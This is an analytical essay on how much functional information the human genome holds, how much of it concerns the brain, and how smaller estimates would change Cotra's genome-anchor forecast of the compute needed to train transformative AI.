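In a 2018 preprint, *How Much Information is Provided by Human Epigenomic Data?*, Gulko and Siepel estimated a much smaller figure of about 13 million bits, or 1.6 MB, for the information "associated with natural selection" across the whole genome. Yet the same analysis suggests that about 8% of bases are constrained, in line with the 8.2% that Rands and colleagues obtained from insertions and deletions. Eight per cent of the genome is about 248 million bases, so each constrained base would hold only about 0.05 bits on average.

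In the preprint, Gulko and Siepel mainly examined how well biochemical maps of the genome predict function. They combined maps of open chromatin, RNA and chemical marks from 115 cell types with the positions of genes and other sequence features. They measured function by signs of selection in the genomes of about 50 people and several other primates. Siepel's group detects selection with a program called INSIGHT, which compares variation among people and differences between species at the sites of interest with those at neutral sites. According to *Extreme purifying selection against point mutations in the human genome*, INSIGHT estimates what fraction of the sites of interest has been under selection since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

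The preprint defines information as a reduction in entropy under its model of evolution. A map of the genome is informative if it helps predict which bases vary and which stay the same. Protein-coding annotations were the most informative, followed by RNA data. The 13 million bits are the entropy in human genetic variation that reflects selection, while nearly all the rest comes from mutation and chance.

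When neutral bases rarely vary, selection can remove little entropy by preventing variation. Suppose that only 1% of neutral bases vary among 50 people and their close relatives. Whether a given neutral base varies then has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so selection that prevents all variation could remove at most 0.08 bits per base. Over 248 million constrained bases, the total would be 20 million bits, the same order of magnitude as the published figure. With a larger sample or more distant species, perhaps 20% of neutral bases would vary, and the same calculation would give about 180 million bits, or 22 MB, for the same genome.

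The 1.6 MB therefore measures how much selection has altered the variation in one set of genomes, not the information needed to specify a human. A base that is identical in everyone adds almost nothing to it, even if any other letter there would be fatal. The figure is close to the bottom of Kimura's range, 1.25 MB, only by coincidence. The journal version, *An evolutionary framework for measuring epigenomic information and estimating cell-type-specific fitness consequences* (2018), keeps the estimate of 8% and the conclusion that mutation and drift dominate, but its abstract no longer includes the figure of 13 million bits.

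### The shortest genome that would still make the same person

Dynomight's "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity" is the compressed size of the most compressible genome that would still produce the same person. The definition starts from a single-cell embryo, so it excludes whatever information the egg and the womb contribute.

Dynomight's measure should be at most slightly above the functional information. Suppose that one genome in 2ᴵ would produce the right person, so that the functional information is I bits. A short program could list pseudo-random genomes, and the first one that works should appear after about 2ᴵ entries. Its position in the list takes about I bits to write down, and the program and that number together describe a working genome. The measure could be far below the functional information if a working genome can contain many exact repeats.

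Corrected for its doubled bits, Dynomight's guess comes to 30 to 375 MB for both copies of the genome, or about 15 to 190 MB for one. The upper end is hard to defend because it requires the exact sequence of a quarter of the genome to matter, two or three times as much as the evidence for constraint supports. The lower end is more plausible, since 8.2% of the genome at half a bit per base comes to about 16 MB. Specifying one particular person instead of a typical human makes little difference. The single-base differences between two people take about 5 MB per copy to store, and only about 8% of them should fall in functional DNA, or fewer because selection removes harmful variants, so the functional differences take at most 0.4 MB per copy.

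### The estimates in megabytes

A reasonable conversion rate for constrained DNA is about 1 bit per base. Specifying an exact protein sequence takes 1.46 bits per base, a typical binding motif in a fixed place takes about 1.2, and a protein that tolerates some changes takes 0.6 to 0.9. Parkhomchuk also arrives at about 1 bit per base for the most functional regions of the human genome, but that figure comes from a fitted curve whose upper end was set in advance at 2 bits. A reasonable low rate is 0.25 bits per base, which is roughly right both for motifs that can move freely and for proteins that can vary as much as the members of a whole protein family.

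| What counts as functional | Millions of bases | MB at 2 bits per base | MB at 1 bit | MB at 0.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole haploid genome | 3,100 | 775 | – | – |
| ENCODE's biochemical activity (80.4%) | 2,490 | 623 | – | – |
| Zoonomia, all constrained bases (10.7%) | 332 | 83 | 42 | 10 |
| Rands and colleagues (8.2%) | 254 | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| Zoonomia, individually identified bases (3.3%) | 101 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
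| Protein-coding exons (1.2%) | 37 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The first two rows have no lower figures because the lower rates come from genes and motifs, and most of the DNA in these rows is neither.

Each figure in the 2-bit column is a maximum for the bases in its row, but only 775 MB is a maximum for the whole genome. Zoonomia's 10.7% is a minimum, so the number of constrained bases could be higher, even though each probably holds less than 2 bits. The 3.3% row leaves out most constrained bases. Its 25 MB matches the limit that Yudkowsky proposed and then withdrew, but this is a coincidence, since both figures involve about a hundred million bases. The lower rates suit this row less well than the others because the test for individual bases already excludes most positions that can change freely.

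Estimates differ mainly because of how function is defined. Replacing ENCODE's 80.4% with the 8.2% of the genome under evolutionary constraint divides the total by almost ten, whereas the best compression of the whole sequence divides it by only 1.4. People who define function by constraint disagree most about how many bits to count per base. Going from 2 bits to 0.25 divides the total by eight, while choosing 8.2% over 10.7% lowers it by less than a quarter.

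## How much of the functional genome concerns the brain

The 8.2% of the genome that Rands and colleagues estimate to be under constraint holds about 32 MB at one bit per base, but that covers the whole body. Cotra's genome anchor uses the size of the whole genome. An AI model has no counterpart to kidneys, bones or an immune system, so a closer comparison would use only the part of the genome that concerns the brain.

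There is no single figure for how much of the functional genome concerns the brain, because most of the genes a brain depends on also serve other tissues. Neurons and liver cells, for example, both need enzymes to burn sugar and repair DNA. The genes for those enzymes belong in a count of the DNA a working brain depends on, but probably not in a comparison between a brain and a neural network. The enzymes' nearest counterpart is the computer the network runs on, and people don't count the design of its chips as part of the model.

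### Genes active in the brain

The Human Protein Atlas is a public catalogue of where in the body each human gene is active. It counts a gene as detected in a tissue if at least about one in a million of the RNA transcripts measured there come from that gene. According to the atlas's page *The human brain proteome*, 15,331 of 20,162 protein-coding genes (76%) are detected in the brain. All but 97 of these, or more than 99%, are also detected in at least one other tissue.

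A stricter rule counts only genes whose activity is higher in the brain than elsewhere. The atlas lists 2,197 of these "elevated" genes, or 10.9% of all genes. They include 475 with at least four times as much RNA in the brain as in any other tissue, and 457 with similarly raised levels in a group of two to five tissues that includes the brain. The other 1,265 meet a looser threshold of four times the average RNA level across all other tissues. The brain has more elevated genes than any other tissue in *The Human Tissue Specific Proteome*, compared with 1,992 in the testis and 978 in the liver.

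About 60% of the genes elevated in the brain are detectable in at least a third of all tissues. The gene for myelin basic protein, part of the insulation around nerve fibres, is elevated in the brain, but the cells that insulate nerves in the rest of the body use it too. Counting only elevated genes also leaves out genes that matter to the brain but are more active elsewhere. About 5,050 genes active in the brain are elevated in another tissue, such as *ANK1* in skeletal muscle.

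These counts depend heavily on the measurements used. *The brain section*, from version 22 of the atlas, lists 2,685 elevated genes and 202 detected only in the brain. *The Brain resource*, from version 23, lists 2,197 and 97. It takes the brain's RNA levels from GTEx, a collection of tissue samples, and this change of data probably accounts for much of the drop.

The atlas also uses a gene's highest expression level in any brain region as its level for the whole brain, which makes it easier for the gene to qualify as elevated. But a gene active in only a few scattered neurons can fall below the detection limit in a sample of mixed tissue.

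### Regulatory elements active in brain cells

Regulatory DNA should divide more cleanly between organs, because a gene that is active in both the brain and the liver can have a separate enhancer for each. *Using a comprehensive atlas and predictive models to reveal the complexity* (Pratt, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a list of regulatory elements active in the brain, compiled for PsychENCODE, a consortium that studies gene regulation in the brain and in psychiatric disorders.

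Of ENCODE's roughly 2.35 million candidate regulatory elements, 361,844 (15.4%) appear to be active in the brain. This count is based on open chromatin in 96 experiments on adult brain tissue and 14 on fetal brain tissue. An element qualified if its signal was above the 95th percentile in at least five adult or five fetal experiments, or above the 99th percentile in one fetal experiment. Of the elements that qualified, 130,908 appear to be active only in the adult brain, 108,206 only in the fetal brain, and 122,730 in both.

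An element on this list can also be active in the heart or the gut, so the 15.4% is not limited to elements that work only in the brain. The figure also depends on the thresholds and on how thoroughly researchers have sampled the brain. Li and colleagues (2023) examined about 1.1 million cells from more than 40 regions of adult brains and found 544,735 elements that were open in at least one of 107 cell types. Ren and Behrens, in *Single-Cell Atlas of Transcription and Chromatin States Reveals Regulatory Programs*, report more than 500,000 elements across 160 cell types.

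ENCODE's registry has since grown slightly, to 2.37 million human elements, according to *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026). If it included all the elements that Li and colleagues found, the share active in the brain would be 23%. That could be an overestimate if researchers have surveyed other organs less thoroughly.

Research on mice shows how far the count can rise. *Single-cell analysis of chromatin accessibility in the adult mouse brain* describes an atlas that covers 2.3 million cells and contains about one million elements, more than 446,000 of them new. ENCODE's registry for the entire mouse has 967,000 elements.

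Pratt and colleagues checked their list against published experiments that put human DNA into mouse embryos to see where it activates a gene. Of the elements active only in the fetal brain, 46% worked as enhancers in the embryonic brain, compared with 19% of elements that weren't on the brain list. The experiments found no activity anywhere for 40% of the elements on the brain list. The list is informative, but it includes many elements with no demonstrated effect and misses some that work in the brain.

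Variants in elements active in both the fetal and adult brain account for 11 times as much of the inherited variation in brain-related traits as average DNA does. The figure is 8.6 times for elements active only in the fetal brain and 5.4 times for those active only in the adult brain. None of the three groups accounts for significantly more of the inherited variation in other traits than average DNA does, which suggests that many of the elements matter mainly to the brain.

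In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, regulatory elements averaged about 264 bases. At that length, the brain-active elements cover about 3% of the genome. They account for roughly a quarter of the inherited variation in brain-related traits, so the rest must come from other DNA, which could include genes that the whole body uses.

### Applying the shares to constrained DNA

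The next table multiplies each share by Rands and colleagues' 254 million constrained bases. This assumes that constrained DNA is spread evenly across genes, so that 10.9% of the genes, together with the regulatory DNA that controls them, have 10.9% of the constrained bases. For the rows on regulatory elements, the calculation assumes that all constrained DNA divides in the same proportions as the elements.

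| What counts as concerning the brain | Share | Millions of bases | MB at 2 bits per base | MB at 1 bit | MB at 0.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes active in the brain | 76% | 193 | 48 | 24 | 6 |
| Regulatory elements, Li and colleagues | 23% | 58 | 15 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Regulatory elements, Pratt and colleagues | 15.4% | 39 | 10 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Genes elevated in the brain | 10.9% | 28 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
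| Genes with four times the RNA of any other tissue | 2.4% | 6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Genes detected only in the brain | 0.5% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

At one bit per base, the functional information concerning the brain ranges from 3.5 MB for genes with elevated expression in the brain to 24 MB for all genes active in it. Uncertainty in the number of bits per base widens this range to between 0.9 and 48 MB. Using Zoonomia's 332 million constrained bases instead would raise every figure by about 30%.

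The even spread is the weakest assumption. Genes that need complicated control probably have more regulatory DNA than average, and many genes involved in brain development may need it. Pratt and colleagues also found that brain-active elements are better conserved than others, so their share of constrained bases should be above 15.4%.

But a more direct count of regulatory DNA gives less than the 5 MB in the table. Pratt's elements cover about 96 million bases if they average 264 bases each. If about 17% of mutations in those bases are harmful, which is Di and colleagues' rate, then about 16 million of the bases are functional. At one bit per base, that is about 2 MB. The table's figure is higher mainly because it also attributes to the brain a share of the constrained DNA outside any known regulatory element.

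### The extra bits needed for a brain

Another rule avoids having to decide whom a shared gene belongs to. It takes for granted everything needed to build the rest of the body and asks how much more information it takes to add a brain. Let F(body) be the fraction of all possible genomes that would build a working body apart from the brain, and F(both) the fraction that would build a working body and a working brain. Then

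extra information = log₂(F(body) / F(both)) bits.

If one in eight of the genomes that could build the rest of the body would also build a working brain, the brain requires 3 extra bits. An enhancer active only in the brain counts in full toward this total. A protein that other tissues also need adds to it only if the brain tolerates fewer changes to that protein than they do. For example, if other tissues would accept any of six amino acids at some site and the brain only three of them, the brain adds one bit.

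The amount of information attributed to the brain depends on whether the brain is counted before or after the rest of the body. Suppose a genome has 20 MB of information that the brain and the rest of the body share, 4 MB that only the brain needs and 8 MB that only the rest of the body needs. Specifying a brain from scratch then takes 24 MB, but adding a brain to an already specified body takes only 4 MB. The count of all genes active in the brain is a rough proxy for the first quantity, and the count of genes with elevated expression in the brain is a rough proxy for the second.

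The smaller quantity is usually the better one to compare with an AI model, but no experiment has measured it. Measuring it would require changing many parts of the genome at once, in many combinations, and finding out how often the result is a normal body with a defective brain. Experiments that delete DNA from mice usually test one or a few regions at a time. Those that rearrange whole human genomes use cells in a dish, which don't develop into a brain.

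The body also can't easily be tested separately from the brain, because an animal whose brain can't control its breathing will die even if its other organs are healthy. Smaller brain defects, like those in Dickel and colleagues' mice, are easy to miss. Comparing species can reveal that mutations in a sequence lowered fitness, but not which organ they damaged.

A reasonable guess is that a few megabytes of the functional genome concern the brain. Regulatory elements active in the brain hold perhaps 2 to 5 MB at one bit per base, though some of that also serves other organs. Human proteins hold about 3 or 4 MB in total, so the 10.9% of genes with elevated expression in the brain would add about 0.4 MB. The brain's extra requirements for shared genes could add more, but nobody knows how much.

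### Yudkowsky's estimate of 7.5 MB

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an informal estimate of 7.5 MB for the brain's wiring in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an edited transcript of his online conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had asked how evolution differs from gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI model's parameters during training, and Yudkowsky answered that the main difference is "the size of the information bottleneck".

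He started with 750 MB for the genome and wrote, "Let's say 90% of that is junk DNA," which leaves 75 MB. He then assumed that a tenth of the remainder was "neural wiring algorithms". He gave no source for either percentage.

The figure for junk DNA is consistent with most estimates of constraint. Ten per cent of three billion bases is 300 million, and those estimates support a range of 200 to 330 million.

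The estimate of a tenth for neural wiring is harder to test because no database has a category for it. It is close to the 10.9% of genes with elevated expression in the brain, but many of those have functions other than wiring, such as insulating nerve fibres or making hormones. Elements active in the fetal brain, where much of the wiring takes place, make up 9.8% of ENCODE's candidate elements, but they too have other functions. Many genes that help wire the brain also function in other tissues, so the share could be higher or lower than a tenth.

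The calculation also implicitly assumes two bits per functional base. At one bit per base, the same percentages give 3.75 MB, and at 0.25 bits they give a little under 1 MB. Therefore, 7.5 MB is probably a somewhat high estimate of the extra information needed for a brain, but of the right order of magnitude.

Yudkowsky also used the figure as an upper limit, arguing that any innate ability to reason about cheaters "has to be packed into the 7.5MB". That limit is too low because shared genes can also contribute to innate abilities. A safer limit is 48 MB, which counts all genes active in the brain at two bits per base, or about 63 MB using Zoonomia's total.

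His broader argument doesn't need a precise figure, because all of these figures are far too small to list the brain's connections. In lecture slides, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador asks how many parameters it takes to specify a simple brain and gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and 7,000 synapses. Naming the two neurons at each synapse would take about 14 kilobytes, which would easily fit in a genome. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at 100 trillion synapses. With nearly 100 billion neurons to choose from, a similar list would take about 900 terabytes. The human genome must instead encode rules for growth and learning, and most of the detail in an adult brain comes from development and experience.

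Some abilities that look innate may therefore take up little or no space in the genome. Yudkowsky cited the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do better when the rule is about catching cheaters than when it is about letters and numbers, and he took this as evidence of built-in cheater detectors. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the transcript tried the task on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. It failed all ten attempts at a standard version but got nine out of ten right when the rule was about not touching a hot stove. The model has no evolved detector and the stove rule doesn't involve cheating, so a familiar situation was evidently enough to help. This weakens the task as evidence for a cheater detector in people, though it doesn't show that they lack one.

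Other commenters disagreed with Yudkowsky about what the 7.5 MB corresponds to in an AI system. One expected it to contain learning algorithms, the layout of the brain's networks, a reward function that determines which outcomes feel good or bad, and reflexes such as control of the heart rate. Most of these are things that AI researchers write by hand in the code that trains a model. A comment on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* gives a similar list and adds that "everything else can be learned". On this view, the closest match for the brain's part of the genome is a model's source code, which is usually far smaller than its file of trained parameters.

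## From genome bytes to model parameters and training compute

Cotra's genome anchor compares the genome to a model's trained parameters instead of its source code. Cotra asked in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. A model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates of the computation, each tied to something in biology, and gave each a probability of being roughly right, including 10% for the genome anchor.

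Under this hypothesis, the model needs about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome by Wikipedia's figure, but uses about as much computation per second as a human brain. Cotra estimates that an ordinary neural network using that much computation would have about 300 trillion parameters, 400,000 times as many. The smaller number is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

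### The formula and its inputs

Cotra calculates the computation needed for training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ,

where P is the number of parameters.

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. In its summary of the report, the research group Epoch AI defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She puts F higher, at about 10¹⁶, because she expects AI designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

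H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word has a very short horizon because the word arrives at once. The genome anchor has a horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years, because evolution needed about a generation to test a change to a genome. Cotra spreads the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so the median is about five years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ subjective seconds.

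The last part, K × Pᵅ, is the number of data points needed, each one horizon long. Part 2 of the report estimates how this number grows with model size, and Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. For 750 million parameters, this gives about 21 billion data points, or 29 per parameter.

Multiplying these middle values gives about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra's stated median is lower, about 3 × 10³³, and Epoch AI's summary gives about 10³³. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of single values, which may explain some of the gap. Using one data point per parameter, a simpler rule from elsewhere in her report, would give 1.3 × 10³³. F, H and K cancel when two genome sizes are compared, so the ratios below don't depend on which median is right.

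### Recalculating with smaller genomes

Cotra wrote that her impression, though she had not looked into it, was that the 750 MB figure is "not very uncertain", and that information in the genome is a much less troublesome concept than the brain's FLOP per second. She is right about storage capacity, but estimates of functional information differ by far more than a factor of ten. According to a footnote in the report, a more careful version would have to consider what fraction of the genome concerns the relevant features of brain development, and how human designs compare with the genome.

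Replacing 750 million parameters with a smaller number P multiplies the training computation by

(P / 750 million)⁰·⁸.

The table applies this to three of the smaller estimates, still at one parameter per byte. The third column scales Cotra's stated median.

| Genome figure | Reduction in compute | Median FLOP | Reduction if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 MB (storage capacity) | none | 3 × 10³³ | none |
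| 64 MB (8.2% of bases, at 2 bits each) | 7-fold | 4 × 10³² | 12-fold |
| 25 MB (3.3% of bases, at 2 bits each) | 15-fold | 2 × 10³² | 30-fold |
| 1.6 MB (Gulko and Siepel) | 140-fold | 2 × 10³¹ | 470-fold |

Because α is below 1, the computation falls by less than the genome does. Going from 750 MB to 25 MB cuts the parameters by a factor of 30 but the computation by a factor of only 15. The uncertainty in horizon length has a larger effect, since going from one subjective year to 32 multiplies the computation by 32. Only the 1.6 MB figure changes the computation by more than that, and it measures how much selection has altered human variation, which is a poor proxy for the size of a design. If, say, 4 MB of the functional genome concerns the brain, the computation is about 66 times smaller than with 750 MB.

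The true horizon could also lie well outside Cotra's range for this anchor. Her three anchors based on ordinary neural networks use horizons from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion. Scott Alexander doubts that the horizon needs to be years long, pointing out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. Shortening the horizon from five years to one month would reduce the computation about 60-fold, roughly as much as counting only the brain's few megabytes instead of the whole genome.

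Cotra allowed for about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of 750 million parameters, or roughly 750,000 to 750 billion. That range includes all four rows of the table, although 1.6 million is close to the bottom. But she copied its width from her uncertainty about how an AI model would compare with a brain, so it wasn't meant to cover doubts about junk DNA. A genome of three billion bases can hold at most 750 MB, so uncertainty about its functional information can only lower the estimate. A forecaster who accepts the lower figures should therefore move the middle of the range down and keep the width for the other uncertainties.

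The effect on the whole forecast is small either way. The genome anchor's median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, so for any amount of computation above that, lowering the genome figure can raise the chance that this anchor is satisfied by at most 50 percentage points. Because the anchor has a weight of 10%, the overall probability rises by at most 5 points.

### How reliable the scaling rule is

Estimates of α have changed since 2020. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the best amount of training data for a language model grows in direct proportion to its number of parameters, which means α is about 1. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, pointed out in a comment on nostalgebraist's post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they will need ten times more computation than Cotra estimated. *Evaluating the Robustness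 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's main results hold up even though the original paper was ambiguous about how to count parameters.

Hilton's correction matters much less for the genome anchor than for the others. A model with 750 million parameters is less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had 175 billion, so estimating how much data it needs doesn't require extrapolating to larger models. Here, a higher α mainly makes smaller genome figures reduce computation more, as the last column of the table shows.

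The assumption about horizons is harder to test. Hilton and colleagues tried it in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), where reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding what it does. They turned the recognition of handwritten digits into a simple game and varied the horizon from 1 to 256 steps. The data needed turned out to be a sum of two parts, a fixed amount and an amount proportional to the horizon:

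data needed = a + b × H.

Doubling the horizon therefore doubles the data only when the part that grows with the horizon is much larger than the fixed part. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens in realistic tasks. If the fixed part is large, Cotra's formula overestimates how much more training a long horizon requires than a short one.

Training methods can also avoid long horizons. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch researcher, notes that running a company involves feedback loops lasting months or years, but that a model could learn mostly from shorter tasks and need only a little experience of the long one. Using the full horizon for all the data would then overestimate the computation. The researcher tentatively concluded that horizon length can't in practice be used to estimate what a transformative model requires.

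A long training run like the one Cotra describes would probably rely on reinforcement learning, where scaling laws are less dependable than they are for language. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward did not extrapolate well to larger training runs. A variant of the Elo chess rating did extrapolate, but the paper argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary tasks. The values K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 could therefore be badly wrong for a learner that gets feedback once every few years, whatever the size of the genome.

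### One parameter per byte

Nothing in biology or machine learning makes a byte of DNA equivalent to a parameter. A byte is eight bits by computing convention. It can encode four bases, whereas a ribosome reads bases in threes. Parameters usually take two or four bytes each, and their storage size doesn't show how much information training has put into them. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, writes that setting a model's parameters equal to the genome's bytes "makes no sense to me".

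Other rules are just as easy to defend. The next table keeps α at 0.8 and compares each result with Cotra's.

| Rule | Parameters | Compute relative to Cotra's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One per bit of storage capacity | 6 billion | 5.3 |
| One per base | 3 billion | 3.0 |
| One per byte (Cotra) | 750 million | 1 |
| One per two bytes | 375 million | 0.57 |
| One per functional base (8.2%) | 254 million | 0.42 |
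| One per byte of functional sequence (64 MB) | 64 million | 0.14 |

The computation falls by a factor of almost 40 from top to bottom, slightly more than the factor from the horizon range. Choosing between bits and bytes alone changes it by a factor of 5.3, nearly as much as choosing between the whole genome and the 8.2% of it under constraint.

One parameter per functional base is probably the best of these rules. P appears in the formula because a model with more parameters needs more data to set them, and the bases that selection preserves are the closest thing in the genome to parameters that evolution had to set. Leaving out nonfunctional DNA divides the parameter count by 12, but counting bases instead of bytes multiplies it by four, so the result is about a third of Cotra's figure. This reduces the training compute by a factor of only 2.4.

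Even this rule is a loose analogy. A base has four possible values, and changing one can affect anything from a single protein to the growth of a whole organ. A parameter can take thousands of values or more, and in an ordinary network it is usually used in one multiplication and one addition each time the network runs. Cotra's K and α come from such networks. There is no evidence that the amount of data needed to set a base follows the same rule, so 750 million is best read as a convenient round number for "about the size of a genome".

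### Two readings of the hypothesis

Cotra gives two interpretations of the genome anchor. The first is that researchers using the methods of 2020 could, with two to five years of trying, design a transformative model that actually has only about 750 million parameters. She is quite sceptical of this, because such a model would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 in the networks people normally train. An ordinary network has a fairly blank design that its builders don't need to understand in detail. With so few parameters, the model would be much closer to a conventional computer program, and its builders would need to know how to write it.

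She also argues that if compact designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them for language, games and images, because they would save a lot of money. A compact design that could work in principle might also be hard to train. Gradient descent relies on knowing how a small change in each parameter would affect performance, and that information might be unavailable or useless if the parameters act through a long process of growth, as genes do.

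In the second interpretation, the model is an ordinary large network, and the size of the genome limits only how many of the network's data points need a long horizon. By Cotra's formula, a network with 300 trillion parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If only the 21 billion calculated from the genome need horizons of years, they make up about one in 30,000 of the total. If all the others have very short horizons, the average horizon is about an hour and a half.

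This second interpretation doesn't require anyone to imitate the genome, and Cotra finds it more convincing, though she remains somewhat sceptical. It also limits how much a smaller genome figure can reduce total compute, because the rest of the training would still take about 10³¹ FLOP, Cotra's median for an ordinary network trained entirely on short horizons. At 1.6 MB, the long-horizon part would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, only twice as much as the rest, so an even smaller genome figure would make little difference to the total.

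### The mouse check

Cotra tested both interpretations by working out what they imply about smaller animals. She supposed that a network would have to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Such a network would have three billion parameters, run at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and have a horizon of one hour. By her formula, training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is consistent with nobody having trained such a network by then.

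Mice have about as much DNA as humans, so the genome anchor would again give 750 million parameters. With one data point per parameter, Cotra calculated a training cost of $2.25 million (her inputs give $2.7 million). Many companies could have afforded that in 2020, but despite various attempts, no model could learn a complex new skill over several subjective minutes. She took this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

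The check is weaker than it looks because Cotra also changed the rule for how much training data each network needs. The ordinary network used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, while the genome version used one data point per parameter. With the same rule for both, the genome version costs about $77 million, a third as much as the ordinary network, so nearly all of the apparent hundredfold saving comes from the change of rule. We can't conclude much from the fact that nobody has spent $77 million on teaching a model to learn video games.

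The check counts more strongly against the hypothesis when the genome figure is smaller. At one data point per parameter, training a mouse-like learner would cost about $230,000 if 64 MB of the genome mattered, and about $6,000 if 1.6 MB did. A university laboratory could afford either. So a forecaster who lowers the genome figure, and with it the estimated computation, should also be less confident that the anchor is right, at least on the first interpretation.

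### Whether anyone can find so compact a design

The absence of low-compute mouse-like learners illustrates a more general objection. A small functional genome shows that a compact design for a brain exists, but not that people can find one. A short description can still be hard to find. For example, a 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, but no computer can find it by trying the possibilities.

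Cotra's evolution anchor puts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, more than ten million times her median for the genome anchor. As Epoch AI points out, the genome anchor relies on researchers using gradient descent to search much more efficiently than evolution did. Replacing 750 MB with 64 MB raises the required advantage over evolution from about 30 million to about 240 million. Junk DNA doesn't make such an advantage more likely, because evolution had to find the functional bases whether or not there was junk around them.

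A genome also works only inside a living cell, which reads it, and its products then grow into a brain according to the laws of chemistry. The size of the genome depends on the machinery that interprets it, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. AI researchers would need their own way to turn a few million numbers into a working network. Cotra writes that they would have to either learn how the genome codes for the brain or invent something at least as effective.

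In *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general AI and is also small enough to search efficiently. A commenter on the review thought the disagreement came down to intuitions about whether the brain relies on some special design outside the reach of current methods. By the commenter's account, Lin puts the probability at about 50% and Cotra at 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous, and none of these estimates depends on the genome's size in megabytes.

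Daniel Dewey used the same genome figure more cautiously in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021). Because the genome is too small to set each synapse separately, Dewey suggests that a model many orders of magnitude smaller than the brain might perform as well. But natural selection also favored small brains, because every neuron uses energy and adds weight, while there was no similar pressure to shorten evolution's search for a good design. The brain may therefore be unusually compact, in which case an AI model trained at reasonable cost would have to be somewhat larger than the brain. Dewey estimates model size from the brain's computation instead of the genome and gets between 2 trillion and 20,000 trillion parameters.

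### How the forecast has fared

Cotra combined the six anchors with projections of computer prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and chose 2050 as a rounded median. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), she moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, after algorithms improved and training runs grew faster than she expected.

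By February 2026, Alexander considered a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Most forecasts by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and AI has advanced quickly since. He credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from ever more computation, and with getting spending and computer prices about right. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, an estimate based largely on one study of image recognition. The actual improvement was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she predicted that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

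The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. In 2023, Epoch AI criticised the six anchors for having too many free variables and proposed a "direct approach", which estimates the computation from scaling laws without reference to biology.

None of these revisions seems to have changed the genome anchor's 750 MB figure. They all concerned growth in computation and algorithms, the scaling rule, or the feedback from AI to AI research. Nobody appears to have published the more careful count that Cotra called for in a footnote.

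On a rough extrapolation, using a smaller genome figure brings the date forward by only a few years. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach the genome anchor's median of 3 × 10³³ around 2030. Using 64 or 25 MB instead of 750 MB changes the date to about 2029, and using 1.6 MB changes it to about 2028. At the slower growth that Cotra expected, the date would be about 2038 with 750 MB and about four years earlier with 1.6 MB.
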